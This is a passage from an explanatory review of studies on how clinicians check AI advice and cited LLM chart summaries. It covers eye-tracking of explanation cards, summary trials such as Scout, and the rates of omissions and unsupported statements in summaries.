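An older trial did include a group that saw AI advice without an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians diagnose short written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the advice came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in very old patients. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When clinicians also saw a saliency map on the patient's chest X-ray, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the advice alone.

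A saliency map leaves the reader to work out what the highlighted area means. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested an explanation that gives the reader something specific to look for in the image. Their 56 participants, from medical students to senior physicians, judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. All of them saw advice that was wrong for six of the 24 images. Half of the participants could also click "View evidence" to open a card that named the region to check and signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card did not reveal whether the advice was right.

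Special glasses recorded where participants looked. The results for the wrong advice were:

| Measure | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between advice and image, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the image, per case | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Accepted the advice without a logged check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Participants who had the card available compared the advice with the image more often, but this did not clearly lead to better decisions. The difference in rejections was about nine decisions out of 168 per group, and Han and colleagues do not present it as an improvement in performance. A study of this size could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 15 percentage points. Detecting a real rise of five points would take roughly 1,400 wrong-advice decisions per group, and more still because each participant makes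 several.

Participants with the card available opened it in at most 37.5% of the wrong-advice cases, where it could have exposed the error. This is an upper limit because the study logged a check when participants either opened the card or inspected the image more closely, for example by zooming in. They checked and then rejected the advice in 25.0% of the wrong-advice cases, and checked but still accepted it in 12.5%.

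*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* found a similar lack of interest in explanations in an experiment with a simulated patient. Physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but still let some unsafe ones through.

### A heart-failure summary with references

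Reviewing a patient's chart differs from judging a single recommendation, because the clinician has to find the relevant facts first. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built summaries for physicians admitting patients with heart failure. They began with a list of items that matter for this disease, such as how well the heart pumps, past heart procedures and doses of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). The software then worked in four steps:

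1. It selected recent notes of a few useful types, including the last discharge summary and the last heart ultrasound report.
2. GPT-4o extracted the information on each item from each note.
3. The software grouped the extracts by item and kept the type and date of the note each came from.
4. GPT-4o wrote a summary from the extracts alone, pointed out conflicts between notes, and added references.

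If $n_j$ is a note of type $t_j$ and date $d_j$, and $b_k$ is an item on the list, the two uses of the model are

$$
E_{j,k} = f_{\text{extract}}(n_j, b_k), \qquad S = f_{\text{abstract}}\big(\{(t_j, d_j, E_{j,k})\}\big),
$$

where $E_{j,k}$ is an extract and $S$ is the summary.

The links from extracts to notes are recorded links, and the references in the summary are cited links. Physicians received the summary but not the table of extracts, which would have made a natural middle level between the summary and the notes. The references were at the bottom of the summary and could not be clicked, so a physician had to scroll down, read the note's type and date, and look for the note in the hospital's record system.

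Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each. They alternated between using the record system alone and using it with the summary.

| Average result | Record alone | Record and summary | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per patient | 10.30 | 9.45 | 0.46 |
| Questions answered correctly | 88.1% | 86.7% | 0.42 |

Neither difference was significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful time saving. Practice had a larger effect than the summary, as physicians averaged 12.50 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last.

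Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions tended to finish sooner (a rank correlation of −0.62 between use and time). This does not show that the summary made them faster, because they may have used it more for patients whose charts were simple. Part of the correlation also comes from how Verma and colleagues measured use. Physicians marked a question as answered from the record if they opened the record at any point, even just to verify the summary. Opening the record takes time, so physicians who checked the summary less would both finish sooner and be counted as using it more.

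By this measure, physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions overall, but the share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures and only 27.6% for questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something a summary mentions than to trust that a missing item is really absent from the chart. If so, the physicians were right to be wary of omissions. Their accuracy was similar when they used only the summary (88.0%) and only the record (86.4%), but this comparison isn't randomised either, because they chose which questions to answer from the summary.

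### Faster work with cited answers

A larger trial did find a clear saving. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model system that Duke University's health system built to search patient records. Scout attaches a citation to every claim in its answers, and clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original data or the relevant part of a note.

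Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven services each completed a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order. The typical time was 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 minutes with the ordinary system, a 37.6% reduction, and participants reported a lower workload with Scout. Senior physicians who did not know which system a participant had used scored the results from 0 to 10. The trial tested whether results produced with Scout were at most half a point worse than those produced with the ordinary system on accuracy, completeness and relevance, and they met this standard on all three.

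Gao and colleagues asked participants to verify their work in Scout or in the record system, so the time saved probably already accounts for some checking. The trial compared Scout only with the record system. A version of Scout without citations might have been faster, or it might have let more errors through. The trial also did not include deliberately wrong answers.

Scout may have saved more time than the heart-failure summary because it could fill in the form the task required, whereas Verma and colleagues' physicians had to find each answer in a general summary. Scout could also search the whole chart, and its citations were much quicker to open.

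### Good citations and missing findings

A pilot in breast surgery shows that clinicians can be satisfied with the citations in a summary that leaves out important findings. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, used GPT-4o to summarise records that patients brought from other hospitals. Each citation gave a file name and page number. Surgeons and physician assistants rated the summaries of 62 charts from 1 to 5:

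| Quality | Charts rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Citations present and appropriate | 85% |
| Accurate | 84% |
| Useful | 81% |
| Succinct | 79% |
| Thorough, without omissions | 55% |

Users reported errors in 25 charts. Two clinicians judged that the error could affect treatment in 13 of them, about a fifth of all the charts. One summary gave the wrong side for the cancer. Another did not mention that a biopsy clip, which marks a tumour's location, had moved. Most errors concerned imaging, and 13 of the 17 imaging errors were omissions, which page references could not reveal.

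Checking also cancelled much of the time saved. On average, users were close to neutral on whether the tool saved time, and their reported mental effort and time pressure did not change significantly. One user pointed out that "proofing" was an extra step they didn't have when writing the summary themselves. Another spent a lot of time converting the text to a particular surgeon's format, a task unrelated to evidence. Only eight people answered the final survey, and there was no comparison group, so the pilot can't show how the citations affected accuracy or time.

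### How often clinicians open the evidence

*Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) counted every click as 29 Norwegian physicians reviewed three complicated patients, whose charts ran to 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages. The tool, DigiTeam, opens with an overview that leads to summaries of each health problem. These link to the clinical notes behind them, so the tool has much the same levels as a traceable AI summary.

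Physicians spent an average of 24 minutes on each chart and opened 8.3 original notes and 2.9 of the links per review. They spent 20% of their time in the full list of notes, slightly more than the 18% they spent in the summaries of health problems. They often looked for notes themselves instead of relying on the summary to find them, which can uncover omissions in the summary.

The figures may not apply to AI, because a physician had written most of the summaries and readers may have seen less need to check them. The study also took place outside working hours with no time limit. Its logs do not show whether opening more links led to better treatment plans.

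Reports on AI systems in daily use contain much less information about checking. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 months in which 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks. Its main results cover costs, response times, types of request and how many users came back, but not how often anyone opened an evidence card. A system with this many users could quickly show which claims people check and which they accept without checking.

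Opening the cited source may not be enough to catch an error. In one case Yeh and colleagues describe, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread a dose described in words and added the amounts up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. A citation to the right note might not have helped a less experienced reader. The team changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and does no dose calculations, which makes checking easier because the reader only has to compare two pieces of text.

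*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average summary from ChatEHR, Stanford's similar system, contains 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradict it. Users are trained to verify the output before they base decisions on it. The estimate may be too high because it comes from an automated checker. When Gao and colleagues manually reviewed some of Scout's answers, they found that the record supported most of the claims a similar checker had flagged.

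*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health who had volunteered to try summaries of earlier visits. Five said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. Clinicians also left optional feedback on 444 summaries. They marked 13 as inaccurate or made up, including one that wrongly said a patient was not taking blood thinners, and 86 as too short or missing something important. Nobody reported a reference that did not match the summary. The references may have been excellent, or clinicians may rarely have followed them, but there is no way to tell without a log of clicks.

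### Liking, use and performance

The studies measured different things, and none of them covers opinions, use of the evidence and the response to wrong advice together:

| Study | Users' opinions | Use of the evidence | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Compulsory | Accuracy up 11.8 points, but 17 of 48 correct answers given up for wrong advice |
| Han and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Card opened in at most 37.5% of wrong-advice cases | No clear gain in rejecting wrong advice |
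| Verma and colleagues | All eight likely to use it | Record opened for 30.5% of questions | No significant change in time or accuracy |
| Gao and colleagues | Lower workload | Participants told to verify | 37.6% faster, quality not worse |
| Park and colleagues | Citations rated highly for 85% of charts | Not logged | Time saving rated neutral |
| Emén and colleagues | Not part of the log study | 2.9 links per review | Not compared |
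| Silberlust and colleagues | 68% rated it good or better for usefulness | Five of 22 sometimes skipped full notes | 18 seconds less per visit, not significant |

Opinions were a poor guide to performance. Seven of Verma and colleagues' eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, although the measured saving was small and uncertain. They may be right, because real chart review involves interruptions and repeated visits to the same record, which the experiment left out. But they could also have been responding to how tidy the summary looked. In the PaperTrail study, opinions changed while behaviour stayed the same.

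Trust is also hard to interpret when the system that shows its sources gives better answers. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a review, describes a randomised comparison between ChatGPT and UroBot, a system that shows its sources when answering questions about urological cancer. Physicians trusted UroBot more, but its recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%). They may have trusted it because of the sources, the better answers, or both.

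The results on time are easier to reconcile. Scout saved time on well-defined tasks with citations that opened in place. The NYU tool saved an average of 49 seconds per visit for the six clinicians who had spent longest on charts, and one second for the other eleven with complete data. This fits the idea that summaries help most when there is a lot to read, but there was no control group, and unusually slow reviewers would tend to speed up somewhat anyway. In breast surgery, corrections and reformatting took up most of the time saved.

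Larger trials are under way or planned, but they may not isolate the effect of showing sources either. UCLA's registered trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, randomly assigns 284 physicians to an AI summary tool or usual care for 90 days. It can show whether the whole tool reduces mental workload, but not whether physicians would have done as well with the same summaries and no sources.

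A hospital that already runs a system like Scout could test the sources separately at little cost. It could randomly vary whether the evidence appears beside the answer or only after a click, and log what people open and how long they take. But measuring how well clinicians reject wrong advice would still require simulated cases, because hospitals can't deliberately give them wrong advice about real patients.
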